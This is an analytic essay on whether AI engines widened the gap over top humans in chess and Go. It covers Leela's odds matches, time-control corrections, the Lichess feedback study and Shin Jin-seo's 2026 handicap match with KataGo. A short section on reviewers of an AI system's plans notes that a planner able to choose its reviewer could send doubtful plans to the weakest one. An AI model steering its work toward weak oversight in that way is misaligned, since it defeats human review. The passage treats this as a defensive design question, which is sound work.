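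Benjamin's match against Leela was the first exhibition match at knight odds with a classical time limit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives his rating as 2473, down from a peak of 2620. He had long experience with engines and had advised IBM on Deep Blue before its 1997 match with Kasparov. Benjamin won two games, Leela won one and five were drawn, according to Kaufman's summary, which Blass (2025) quoted in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Benjamin's wins came in the first two games. After the first day the team let Leela search 50% more positions per move, and it won one and drew four of the remaining five games.

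A day after this match, Caruana, then second in the world rankings, managed only one draw in nine blitz games against the same version. Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, tried in the spring. According to Kaufman's account, quoted by Guier (2025) in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, Nakamura had planned to play three games, won the first and lost the next two. He kept playing in the hope of a second win, but ended with one win, two draws and 13 losses. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* quotes his description of the games: "I think I'm okay and then I'm not okay at all." His score of 12.5% was still much better than that of other players in the world's top 50, who had scored 4% in 80 games without a win.

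Nakamura did better with an extra rook but still lost, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. He had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference, as Kaufman (2025) wrote in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Nakamura also drew a bullet match in which Leela started without its queen.

The largest classical test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that 19 players met Leela for prize money, with supervision at the club to rule out cheating. They played 31 of the 38 games at rook odds. In those games, the players' ratings ranged from about 1900 to 2463, and Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Its 71% score corresponds to an Elo difference of 155, which, added to its opponents' average rating of 2166, gives a performance rating of 2321. A player at that level should therefore score about half the points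 when Leela starts without a rook. All five human winners had an accuracy of at least 97% on Lichess's scale, which grades moves with Stockfish, while some players lost with 90–92%.

The 2321 figure may be too low or too high. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise, so Leela's real performance was probably better. Leela also allowed early draws by repetition when it had a bad position. Weaker players accepted these draws, while stronger ones played on and often lost. Against the titled players alone, Leela's performance rating was 2417.

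Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize that Kaufman offered in March 2026 for beating Leela at "queen for knight", where Leela starts without its queen and the human without a knight. The prize would go to the first titled player with a strong blitz rating to make a positive score over 30 consecutive games. Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games against strong players, mostly at three minutes with no added time, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Over 400 more games followed before Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, won the prize. He lost more games than he won on his first day, and said that many earlier bullet games against the queen-odds version had helped him.

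A challenge with two missing knights, played at 3+0, began on 21 March. The prize was for the first player with a positive score and at least ten wins. Kaufman thought winning it would probably take someone of about 2700 strength, although the international master Kacper Drozdowski had convincingly beaten this version at 3+1 a few days earlier.

### The effect of thinking time

Most of Leela's impressive results come from blitz. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, that Leela played at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a performance rating of 2909. That is 588 points higher than its 2321 in Jerusalem, a difference Kaufman rounds to 600. Leela played at about blitz speed in both cases, so the difference mainly reflects how much better people play when they have time to think.

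The 600-point difference is probably too high, because it compares top grandmasters with a field averaging 2166, and Leela's performance rises with the strength of its opponents. With the titled players in Jerusalem, the difference is 492 points, close to the 500 that Kaufman gives as the usual estimate for normal chess.

Kaufman's estimate for Nakamura allows a rough check. Kaufman thinks tripling a player's time is worth about 200 Elo points. In a 60-move game, a player gets 5 minutes in total at 3+2 and 120 minutes at 90+30. The longer time control therefore gives 24 times as much time, or about 2.9 triplings, which would be worth about 580 points.

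Nakamura's result looks much less extreme with this correction. His score of 12.5% corresponds to a deficit of 338 Elo points. At 10+5, with three times as much time, the deficit would shrink to 138 points and he would score about 31%. Kaufman also suspects that Nakamura resigned some games he could have drawn, because he only wanted another win. If Nakamura had scored 3 points instead of 2, the same calculation would give him 42% at 10+5.

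Even a little extra time helps human players. In the queen-for-knight challenge, one added second per move lowered Leela's performance by more than 100 points, although the players had also gained experience by then. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, and without added time a player can run out of time in a winning position.

Changes in the time limit therefore make the series look steeper than it is. Smerdon had about 25 minutes for a 60-move game in 2020, and Nakamura had 5 minutes in 2025. By the same rule of thumb, this difference alone is worth about 290 Elo points.

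### Engines trained for odds games

Specialised training distorts the series even more. To make the odds network, the volunteers had the existing version of Leela play many games without a knight against an engine that imitates strong human play, then continued training the network on these games. It learned which positions are difficult for a human-like opponent who is a knight ahead, a skill of little use in an ordinary game between engines.

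In the thread on Benjamin's match, Kaufman (2025) wrote that Leela plays worse at odds if it searches too deeply. A deep search finds that every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the engine picks the move that delays defeat the longest. After a shallower search, it can still choose a move that a person will probably answer wrongly. The team found the best amount of search by testing against engines that imitate grandmasters, and settled on 20,000 positions per move at knight odds and 800 at queen odds. They later raised the knight-odds limit to 30,000.

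A forum user objected that the Benjamin match was a handicap of a knight plus a hundredfold difference in time. Benjamin did have far more time than Leela, but Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt Leela, so the time difference did not weaken the engine in these games.

An engine's strength on even terms appears to be quite different from its strength at odds. Kaufman reports that the specialised versions are far better at odds than any normal engine, at least against programs trained on human games. In *LeelaPieceOdds upgraded*, Kaufman put the gain from a single new network at about 100 Elo points for handicaps of several pieces. A 2020 comment under Smerdon's *Komodo vs Smerdon* described then-recent versions of Leela as much weaker at odds than other engines, although Leela was among the best engines on even terms.

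People have had little chance to specialise in the same way. Grandmasters rarely practise with an extra knight from the first move, and opening theory is of limited help there. Kaufman says that the grandmaster David Paravyan lost or drew well over a hundred blitz games at knight odds before winning one, and then won a few more. Navara's preparation and Xiong's improvement after the first day also suggest that players can learn to handle these games. The matches therefore partly measure the difference between a trained specialist and a novice at this form of chess.

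### How much widening remains

A comparison over time should at least hold the odds and the time limit constant. At knight odds and 15+10, Komodo Dragon, a later version of Komodo, had the best earlier record. Marcogio9 gives it 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three matches against grandmasters. That is a score of 33%, or a deficit of 120 Elo points. The specialised Leela network scored 83% against Lenderman, a lead of 280 points. Ignoring differences between the grandmasters, the engines gained about 400 points at this handicap.

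The blitz matches suggest how much of this came from specialisation. Navara and Liang had almost the same rating and both played at 3+2 with an extra knight, nine months apart. Navara scored 75% against Leela with contempt, and Liang scored 20% against the specialised network, a difference of about 430 Elo points. The samples are very small, with six games for Navara and ten for Liang, and Navara may have prepared better. But specialised training could account for the whole 400 points without any increase in the engines' general strength.

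Older results support this reading. Kaufman recalls that around 2015, a blitz match at knight odds between the best engine and an ordinary grandmaster, rated about 2500, was roughly even. Navara, rated 2688, scored 75% against the unspecialised Leela, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2688 − 191, also about 2500. So after nine years of progress, an engine without a network trained for odds could still only match an ordinary grandmaster in blitz at knight odds, even with contempt.

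In classical chess, somewhat more of the widening may remain after correcting for specialisation. Kaufman recalls that engines around 2015 could barely give a knight to players rated about 2100. The result against Benjamin corresponds to a performance of about 2430, and by the end of 2025 Kaufman estimated that a knight-odds match would be even against a player rated about 2600. The increase is therefore 330 to 500 points. Subtracting about 400 for specialisation leaves at most about 100 points over the decade, and possibly nothing. The uncertainty is larger than this remainder because the 2100 figure is a recollection, the 2600 figure is mostly a judgement by the person who tunes the engine, and the correction for specialisation comes from blitz.

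The specialised engines can beat players who would have won comfortably against an earlier engine, so the gap has widened if it is measured by who wins. But this advantage comes largely from provoking mistakes rather than finding better moves. Engines have certainly found better moves in games on even terms. In its developers' tests, Stockfish gained 150 points between the version that lost to DeepMind's AlphaZero in 2017 and version 11, and up to 186 more between versions 15 and 19. At most a small part of these gains has carried over to the handicap an ordinary engine can give a grandmaster.

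## The case that learning lifts weaker players more than it brings the best closer

Before strong engines were available, professional Go players learned from books and old games and discussed their own games in groups, so the quality of their training depended partly on their colleagues. Since 2017, anyone with a suitable computer has been able to study with an engine stronger than every human. Supporters of a third view expect this to help weaker professionals most, because they have more faults to correct. The gap among humans would then shrink, while the best player would move less toward the engine's level than weaker players would.

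The best player's remaining mistakes are mostly small slips that are hard to learn from, which may limit how much an engine helps. One could still expect an engine to help that player most, because weaker professionals could always learn from better players and the very best had nobody better to learn from.

Three claims often get mixed up in this debate: that the average professional improved, that weaker professionals improved more than stronger ones, and that the best human is now closer to the frontier. The first two can be true when the third is false, as in this invented example:

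| Loss per move, in percentage points of winning chance | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker professional | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Average professional | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Best human | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Best engine | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Everyone improves, and the gap between the weaker professional and the best human shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6 points, but the gap between the best human and the engine grows from 0.5 to 0.7 points.

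There is good evidence that average play improved in the opening, although not everyone accepts it. TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player, argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the data of Shin and colleagues suggest only a minimal effect on human performance. The gain per move is small, but it adds up to roughly 3 points over the opening, which is enough to change the result of a close game.

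### Gains by skill, age and country

Choi and colleagues found that, after the release of the first open superhuman engine, the loss per move fell by up to 44.8% in the strongest tenth of professionals and by up to 49.3% in the weakest groups. They concluded that the gap between top players and the others had narrowed.

How much the gap between strong and weak players narrowed depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose a strong professional lost 2 percentage points per move before the release and a weak one lost 3. With these improvements, they would lose 1.10 and 1.52 points, so the difference would fall from 1 point to 0.42. If the weak player had improved by only 44.8%, like the strong player, the difference would still have fallen to 0.55. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from both players cutting their losses by nearly half, and less than a quarter comes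 from the weak player's faster progress. The weak player's loss would go from 1.5 times the strong player's to about 1.4 times.

Choi and colleagues also compared how the full range of results, from the worst openings to the best, shifted for younger and older players. The younger players gained at every level, and most at the bottom. But each result is one player's opening in one game, so the bottom also includes poor openings by strong players. Very poor openings could have become rarer without weaker players catching up.

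Younger and older professionals played the opening about equally well before the release, but afterwards the youngest third improved by 0.338 percentage points per move more than the oldest third, and the middle third by 0.248 points more. The younger half also won more often against older players. After adjusting for rank and other differences between players, Choi and colleagues found that the younger half's chance of winning had risen by 2.4 percentage points, and they attributed about a fifth of that increase to better opening moves.

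A gap also opened between countries. In the 2021 draft by Choi and colleagues, Japanese professionals improved less than Chinese and South Korean ones. The engine was free to download in all three countries, so the difference probably came from how much players used it. An expert told the researchers that the Japanese adopted engines more slowly partly because they regard Go as an art form.

Choi and colleagues had no records of who studied with an engine or for how long. Age and nationality are only rough substitutes.

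### Who asks for feedback

Players on Lichess can use Stockfish to grade every move of a finished game for free, and researchers can see which games were analysed. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, used these records to study who seeks feedback and who improves. Because the records don't show who requested an analysis, the study used games between people and bots, where the human player almost certainly made the request.

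They identified 129 bots and collected up to 50 games per person, which gave them 403,010 games by 52,251 players. They used Stockfish 16 to grade about 70 million moves and converted the grades into an accuracy score from 0 to 100 for each game. The average score was 88.

Players asked for feedback on 15% of the games, and did so more often after wins (21%) than after losses (11%). Stronger players were more willing to study their losses, and a rating advantage of about 300 points raised the odds of doing so by roughly 23%. Studying losses seemed to help, as each analysed loss was associated with an increase of 0.05 accuracy points in later games. Each analysed win was associated with an equal decrease, so feedback made no difference on average.

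These figures could reflect motivation, since serious chess players study their losses and also improve in other ways. To separate the effect of analysis from that of motivation, Riedl and Bogert used two factors that affect whether a player uses the feature but should not otherwise affect how well that player performs: whether the player had already discovered the feature, and how many games other people analysed on the same day. With this correction, the separate effects of analysing losses and analysing wins also fell to zero.

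The correction is open to doubt, because players may well discover the feature just as they become more serious about chess. The study also covers little time for players to improve, since they took 53 days on average to play 50 games against bots.

Riedl and Bogert divided the players into a stronger and a weaker half. They estimated a gain of 0.037 accuracy points per analysed game for the stronger half and 0.021 for the weaker half, and concluded that access to AI widens the skill gap.

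But the difference is tiny. The average player analysed 1.2 games, so the stronger half's additional gain is about 0.02 points. Even after 49 analysed games, it would be about 0.8 points, while the accuracy scores in the data have a standard deviation of 6.5.

These two estimates also leave out the correction for motivation. If feedback has no causal effect on anyone, it cannot have widened the gap, and motivated players would have pulled ahead by other means. Riedl and Bogert acknowledge that this is an open question. Their data are much better evidence about who seeks feedback than about whether feedback makes players more unequal.

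The results from Lichess are compatible with broad gains among Go professionals. A professional's income depends on winning, so even weaker professionals have a strong reason to study their losses. On Lichess, 71% of players analysed none of their games in the sample. Free access may be enough to improve the play of people who already study for a living, while doing little for people who play for fun.

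### Wider access to training

Engines may also help players who had fewer chances to train with the strongest professionals. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) reports that AI has made training accessible to more people and that more women are climbing the ranks as a result. The South Korean professional Choi Jeong reached the final of a major international tournament in 2022, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo.

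Engines plausibly contributed to this, because someone whom the best study groups overlooked can now get an expert judgement of every move at home. But one player's success cannot show that engines caused a general rise, and women's results could have improved for other reasons. Choi and colleagues collected the players' genders for their 2021 draft, so researchers could compare men's and women's improvement the way they compared age groups.

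### A misread graph

People have misread a graph from Choi and colleagues as showing that, within a few years, the weakest professionals were playing better than the strongest had before AI. If that were true, it would be strong evidence for the third view.

The graph shows the average quality of professional moves for each week from 2015 to 2019. The narrow shaded band around the trend is a 95% confidence interval, which shows how precisely the data determine the average, not the range from the weakest players to the strongest. The band rises well above its earlier level after 2017, but this does not show that the weakest players have overtaken the old champions.

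The difference is easiest to see in the formula. If individual results have a standard deviation of s, the average of n independent results has a standard error of

s / √n

The data contain about 190 results per week, with a standard deviation of 1.07 percentage points. The standard error of a weekly average is therefore about 0.08 points, and its confidence interval is about ±0.15 points. With ten times as many games, the interval would shrink to about a third of that, even if the players differed as much as before.

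The spread between players is much larger, with a standard deviation of 0.67 points in their personal averages. If these averages follow a normal distribution around the 2.47 points that professionals lost per move before the release, 95% of players fall between about 1.2 and 3.8. A player at the weak end who improved by 49.3% would go from 3.8 to 1.9, which is better than the old average but still worse than the 1.2 points of the strongest players before AI.

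The true spread is probably somewhat smaller than 0.67, because this figure includes chance variation among players with few games and changes between 2015 and 2019. The true spread would have to be about 0.4 or less for the weakest players to catch up with the old elite. Even then, they would have caught up only in the first thirty moves, the part of the game that professionals can most easily prepare with an engine.

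### Shin Jin-seo's lead

Shin Jin-seo is the main counterexample to the claim that engines mainly levelled the field, because levelling should have shrunk the best player's lead. He already ranked first in the world in 2020 and still did when he played KataGo in July 2026, according to 권준영 (2026), in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. In the interview with Lantz, Morse described Shin as number one by a significant margin and far more dominant in Go than Carlsen is in chess. Lee Sedol has called the skill gap between himself and Shin one of "heaven and earth", according to 장 (2026), in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다*.

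The published ratings are less helpful than these judgements suggest. Live in the Future gives Shin a rating of 3697, 157 points above Lee's rating in 2016, and attributes the whole gain to AI. But Go Ratings listed Shin at 3863 in May 2024. The two figures differ by 166 points, more than the supposed gain over Lee. The Go Ratings figure is better because it comes directly from a rating list and has a date.

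Neither figure shows the size of Shin's lead, which requires the rating of the second-ranked player on the same list and date. Elo ratings also do not reflect improvement that all professionals share, so a comparison with 2016 would miss it. Live in the Future also describes the 157 points as a 4.4% increase, but a percentage of an Elo rating is meaningless.

Shin's rivals have the same engines but evidently have not matched his results. The Asia Business Daily reports that national Go teams now do 70 to 80% of their training with AI. Shin has used engines since 2017, when he was a teenager, and has described studying their suggestions and using them to predict his opponents' early moves. A stronger player may also choose better moves to test with an engine and understand more of its analysis.

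Shin Jin-seo's exceptional career is only one case, so it is weak evidence about the effect of engines. Go had dominant champions before strong engines existed, such as Lee Chang-ho in the 1990s, and Shin might have led his generation without engines.

His rivals could also have come closer to him in points while beating him less often. Steadier play can let the stronger side win more often by a smaller average margin, as in the invented match between a human and an engine.

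If Shin's lead in points did grow, the third view would be wrong about the very best player. Other professionals now lose less per move than before 2017, so Shin could have extended his lead only by improving even more. He would then have gained more than they did on any fixed engine, though he may not have gained on the frontier.

### What reviewers gain from a higher floor

An institution that has to judge an AI system's plans would benefit if its weaker reviewers improved, even if its best reviewer learned nothing, because one person cannot review everything. This assumes that people who get better at a task also get better at judging other people's work on it.

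For example, suppose an institution has twenty reviewers. The best one misses 5% of the dangerous plans and each of the others misses 20%. If the institution assigns each plan to one reviewer at random, it misses 19.25% of the dangerous ones. Training that halves the error rate of the nineteen weaker reviewers would reduce this to 9.75%. Making the best reviewer perfect instead would reduce it only to 19%.

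The weakest reviewer's skill matters even more if a planner can influence who reviews its plans. The planner could then send every doubtful plan to that reviewer, and the skill of the others would offer no protection.

Institutions can also ask several reviewers to check the same plan and reject it if any of them objects. If three reviewers each miss 20% of the dangerous plans and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them. Training that cuts each reviewer's miss rate to 10% would lower this to 0.1%.

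But players who learn from the same system may start to make the same mistakes. Riedl and Bogert examined 42 major updates to Lichess and found signs that play was becoming more similar. After the 24 updates that affected the analysis feature, the variety of openings on the platform fell by 0.14 standard deviations within 15 days, while after the other 18 it rose by 0.19. Some of the lost variety may have been bad openings that players were right to drop, and players who use similar openings don't necessarily share blind spots.

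For a panel of reviewers, shared blind spots could outweigh the benefit of training. If all three trained reviewers overlook the same 10% of dangerous plans, the panel misses 10%, compared with 0.8% for the three untrained reviewers who make independent mistakes. An institution should therefore train some reviewers with a different system or without one. It should also have reviewers study the plans they misjudged, since Lichess players were only about half as likely to analyse a loss as a win.

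## What handicap games in Go say about the size of the gap

A handicap match compares today's best player directly with today's best engine, which the studies of human moves and the engines' rating lists can't do. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul, receiving two stones in each, and won 2–1. The result surprised many people who thought KataGo was much further ahead.

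### The three games

Shin had five hours for each game and 30 seconds per move after that. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate during Shin's turns. According to *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026), Shin earned 50 million won per game and another 50 million per win, plus a car worth about 100 million won if he won at least twice. He chose a two-stone handicap because he considered an even game unwinnable and thought three stones would favour him.

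In the first game, on 17 July, KataGo almost immediately approached a corner from an unusual distance. Morse, the teacher whom Lantz interviewed, says that Shin took this as a sign that KataGo would play moves designed to exploit him rather than the best moves. Shin first played too defensively, then tried to make up for it by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost. He resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (강, 2026) also links the heavy defeat to the unexpected early move.

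Shin won the second game, on 19 July, by 4.5 points. It took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) reports that it lasted 290 moves. Shin's opening went to plan, but KataGo attacked in the middle game, and Shin told reporters afterwards that he had briefly thought he was losing (羊城晚报). Morse could not recall anyone surviving such a fight against KataGo before.

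The third game, on 21 July, was much quieter. Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) describes a contest over territory without fierce fighting in the middle game. Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

### How Shin protected his lead

Shin began the second game with the "flying knife", a standard corner sequence that can run to about 50 moves and fill a quarter of the board. If both sides play it correctly, neither gains anything. This suits the player who is ahead, because the opponent has less of the board left in which to catch up.

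The flying knife is so complicated that professionals still make mistakes in it against each other. Morse thinks KataGo allowed it because its estimates don't account for what an opponent has memorised. A player who had to work out the sequence during the game would probably make a mistake, but Shin had already learned the correct moves from KataGo.

Live in the Future's *The World’s Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* argues that Shin won by abandoning the engine's way of playing. Shin's comments partly support this. He said that copying AI moves had led him into heavy fighting and easy losses, and Edaily's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026) quotes him as saying that he played his own Go instead. But the flying knife worked because he had studied it with an engine. Shin seems to have given up the engine's complicated fighting style while keeping much of what he had learned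 from it.

He also gave up points on purpose to make positions simpler. Suppose a player is 12 points ahead and can choose between two moves. One keeps the whole lead but starts a fight, after which the final margin has a standard deviation of 10 points. The other gives up 2 points but settles the position, so the standard deviation falls to 5. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the chance of winning is Φ(12/10), or 88%, after the first move and Φ(10/5), or 98%, after the second.

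Simpler positions also require less positional judgment, Shin's greatest weakness compared with KataGo. In Morse's opinion, Shin was better than KataGo at calculating sequences of moves in all three games, but KataGo was much better at judging the resulting positions. Shin might correctly calculate two continuations and still not know which would put him 9 points ahead and which 8.

### The points Shin gave back

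Subtracting Shin's winning margin from his head start gives the number of points that KataGo gained on him during the game:

points given back = head start − winning margin

If the two-stone head start is worth 18.5 points, he lost 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third. Because the value of two stones is uncertain, the table also shows the results for the lowest and highest estimates, 17 and 21.5 points.

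| Game | Result for Shin | Given back, if the head start was 17 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | lost by resignation | more than 17 | more than 18.5 | more than 21.5 |
| 19 July | won by 4.5 | 12.5 | 14 | 17 |
| 21 July | won by 11.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 10 |

Shin lost an average of about 0.10 points more per move than KataGo in the second game and 0.06 more in the third. Shin's own losses were probably somewhat higher, since these figures subtract KataGo's. Even so, an average this low leaves little room for large mistakes.

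Morse did not believe the conclusion he drew from the third game, that Shin needs less than half of the head start he received, and called it absurd. He reasoned that a fair komi is about 7 points, so a player who gives back only 7 could take Black without komi and finish about level. The first game is a good reason to doubt the conclusion.

The average over the whole match depends heavily on how we count that first game, because Shin resigned and we don't know how many points he would have lost by. If he gave back only the 18.5 points he started with, the average is about 13 points per game. If he would have lost by 20 points had he played on, he gave back 38.5, and the average rises to about 20.

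### Why the match is not a clean measure

Three games are too few to estimate Shin's chance of winning precisely. With two wins, a 95% confidence interval for that chance runs from 9% to 99%. A player with only a 20% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 10% of the time. The result makes it unlikely that a two-stone handicap is far too small for Shin, but it doesn't show that two stones make the match even.

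Shin also had much more time to think than KataGo. KataGo made about 145 moves in the second game, so it used at most 48 of the 290 minutes and Shin used about four hours. If KataGo had also calculated during Shin's turns, it would have had up to six times as much thinking time, or 2.6 doublings. At 150 to 250 Elo points per doubling, this would add roughly 390 to 650 points against another engine. The real benefit would be smaller, because KataGo would spend part of that time on replies that Shin never played. Extra search probably also helps less when an engine already searches deeply, and one observer estimated that KataGo examined more than 100,000 positions per move in this match.

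The human's extra time may matter more than the engine's lost time. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol told Kim about games he played against AI after retiring. He lost even with two stones, but later barely won when he had unlimited time and the AI had 20 seconds per move. Lee did not name the program or say whether he also took stones in the later game. If he did, then even in retirement he had already done about as well as Shin under similar conditions.

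KataGo may not have used its handicap mode either. Morse thinks the organisers had turned down some of its features for handicap games, which would explain why it played less aggressively than expected. But its strange early move in the first game would be extremely rare with the mode off. If the mode was on in that game and off in the others, the match result combines games played against KataGo with different settings.

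Even with perfect settings, the points Shin gave back would not equal the points he would lose in an even game. He gave up some of them deliberately, which makes the gap look larger than it is. KataGo also started every game against Shin far behind, and an engine in that position may lose points through risky moves, as in the computer games that Cerioli and colleagues studied. That would make the gap look smaller than it is.

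Shin saw little of this risk-taking. According to Live in the Future, he told The Korea Economic Daily that KataGo doesn't play low-probability gambits even when it is behind. If so, KataGo may have lost few points through desperate moves, but it also gave Shin fewer chances to make mistakes. An engine trained to play against a weaker opponent would have put him in more difficult positions.

### How an engine learns to play a weaker opponent

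An engine that trains only against itself learns which moves work against an equally strong opponent. In a handicap game, a different move may be better. Suppose a trick move loses 2 points if the opponent answers correctly and gains 10 if they don't. If the opponent goes wrong with probability e, the average gain is

10e − 2(1 − e) = 12e − 2

The move gains points on average when the opponent goes wrong more than one time in six. It loses an average of 1.8 points against a copy of the engine that goes wrong 2% of the time, but gains 1.6 against a person who goes wrong 30% of the time. An engine therefore needs an estimate of how often its opponent will go wrong.

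KataGo learns this from unequal games against itself. In some training games, one side can examine up to eight times as many positions per move as the other, and both sides receive this information as an input. The side with more search learns to seek positions where a shallow search fails, while the other learns to keep the position simple. Some training games also start with handicap stones or an altered komi, so the network is trained on handicap positions too. For a handicap game, the user turns on an input indicating that KataGo can search further than its opponent.

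The same network plays both sides, so it can't rely on a fixed set of tricks. Once the stronger side finds a trap that works, the weaker side learns to avoid it. The network instead develops a general skill at making positions difficult for a player who searches less.

But people differ from an engine with less search in ways that KataGo doesn't learn from these games. They memorise long sequences, get tired, and overlook some kinds of move more often than others. Wu, KataGo's creator, considers its training for handicap play relatively minor. He thinks strong human players would do better than KataGo at giving more than six stones to much weaker opponents, because KataGo doesn't account for what people find difficult.

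A more specialised engine could learn to imitate people from the millions of games they have played online, then train against these imitations, much as Leela's odds versions did in chess. Top players could then need a larger handicap even if engines had become no stronger in games without one.

### Earlier matches and a specialised engine

Other handicap games give a rough idea of whether Shin's result was unusual. They differ in almost every condition that matters.

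| Date | Human side | Engine | Handicap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Lee Sedol | HanDol | about 13 points | one win each |
| many casual games | professionals | FineArt | two stones | engine won about 90% |
| April 2026 | mid-ranked professionals | GreenSpot | mostly four to six stones | close to even at about five |
| July 2026 | Shin Jin-seo | KataGo | two stones | Shin won 2–1 |

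HanDol, a South Korean engine, finished third in a computer tournament in August 2019. According to *Human vs AI handicap go* (Smith, 2019), Lee played two games against it with one extra move at the start, and one game on even terms. HanDol kept its komi in the handicap games, so Lee's advantage was one full move, or about 13 points. He won the first handicap game and lost the other two.

Lee won one of the two games at 13 points because HanDol overlooked a short tactical sequence that Smith, a much weaker player, could follow with a little help. That win shows more about a fault in HanDol than about how many points Lee would normally have lost, so the one-all score is weak evidence that the gap was smaller than Shin's match suggested seven years later.

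FineArt, an engine made by the Chinese company Tencent, plays casual games against professionals on the Fox Go server. The professional receives two stones, and each side has one minute per move. According to Morse, FineArt wins about 90% of these games, a little less against the very best players and a little more against others. When professionals win, it is usually by 0.5 to 3.5 points, so Shin's 11.5-point win was unusually large.

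These games suggest that two stones are too few at this speed. If we assume that final margins have a standard deviation of 8 points, a player who wins 10% of the time loses by an average of 1.28 × 8, or about 10 points. The professionals would then need about 29 points for an even match instead of 18.5, which is close to the 32.5 points that three stones are worth. A larger or smaller standard deviation would change this estimate, but two stones would still leave the professionals well short of an even match.

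FineArt is probably weaker than today's KataGo. Go players online report that KataGo had passed it by May 2024 and that Tencent hasn't improved it for more than four years. So Shin did much better against what is probably a stronger engine than top professionals usually do against FineArt. The comparison is weak, though, because the professionals played FineArt in casual games with a minute per move, while Shin had hours to think and a great deal of money at stake.

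GreenSpot was the first public test version of an AI built specifically for handicap games against people. PR Newswire's *Beyond AlphaGo, Can AI Earn Trust Even in Human Context?* (2026) announced seven games in Seoul on 14 April, against professionals ranked roughly 313th to 446th in the world. The players had five minutes each, followed by three periods of 30 seconds. GreenSpot ran on a single graphics card and received no komi. After each game, the handicap would rise or fall by one stone depending on who won.

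People who followed the games online reported two human losses at five stones, a human win at four, and a last game at three stones that ended when one side ran out of time, perhaps because of a technical fault. If all seven games took place and there were no other losses at five stones, only one sequence fits the rule for adjusting the handicap. The professionals would have lost at five stones, won at six, lost at five, won at six, and then won at five and four before the last game at three. That sequence puts an even match near five stones, or almost 60 points by the same arithmetic that gives 19.5 for two stones.

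GreenSpot's opponents were much weaker than Shin and had far less time, so its five stones do not mean that it was three stones stronger than KataGo. One spectator also thought that in some of the games the humans lost, they played moves no professional should play, and that players with more practice at handicap games would have kept their positions solid. Measuring how much the special training contributed would require games between an ordinary KataGo and the same professionals at the same speed.

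### Whether the best human has gained on the engine

Optimists read the 2026 match as evidence that the best human is catching up. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) says the match was meant to show that people can learn to play better with the help of AI. Shin won at a handicap where professionals usually lose, against an engine stronger than FineArt, partly by using openings he had learned from engines. A professional in 2015 would very likely have played the flying knife less accurately.

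But Go Magic also says that the two stones and the extra time were designed to give Shin and his opponent a roughly equal chance. A fairly even result therefore shows that the organisers estimated the gap well, but it isn't evidence that the gap used to be larger.

Other evidence suggests that people familiar with the engines already expected a gap of about two stones. Shin picked that handicap before the match. Wu had estimated about two stones for the very best professionals at tournament speed, and perhaps three or four for some weaker professionals or for extremely fast games. On this reading, many people were surprised only because they had confused how reliably KataGo wins even games with how many points it wins by.

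Even a stable gap would mean that the best human had improved considerably, because KataGo has become much stronger since 2020. If two stones were about the right handicap for that player then and still are, the player must have gained as many points as KataGo. However, there is no comparable match from 2020, and the casual games provide no year-by-year record of the required handicap.

Shin may also be an exception. He leads other professionals by a wide margin, and both FineArt's results and Wu's estimate suggest that most of them would need more than two stones. If so, the match shows how far Shin is from the engine rather than what engine study does for experts in general.

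The evidence best supports the second explanation, that the best human needs roughly two stones at tournament speed with much more time than the engine, and probably needed them before the match too. Shin's exceptional strength is consistent with this, since it explains why others do worse. There is no earlier match to compare with, so we don't know whether he has gained on the engines.

### The lag in years

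People discussing the match online also estimated how many years humans lag behind engines. One set of ratings put Shin at 3060 and the AlphaGo version that beat Lee in March 2016 at 3040, which means Shin would score about 53% against that version. On those ratings, the best human of July 2026 would be about as strong as the best engine of March 2016, a lag of slightly more than ten years.

Lee's 1–4 loss to AlphaGo, which corresponds to a deficit of 240 Elo points, allows a rough check. If Shin is 157 points above the Lee of 2016, the doubtful figure from Live in the Future, he would be 83 points below AlphaGo and would be expected to score about 38% against it. The 240 points are also uncertain because they come from only five games. Shin's advantage over Lee may be larger than 157 points, since ratings can miss improvement that players share.

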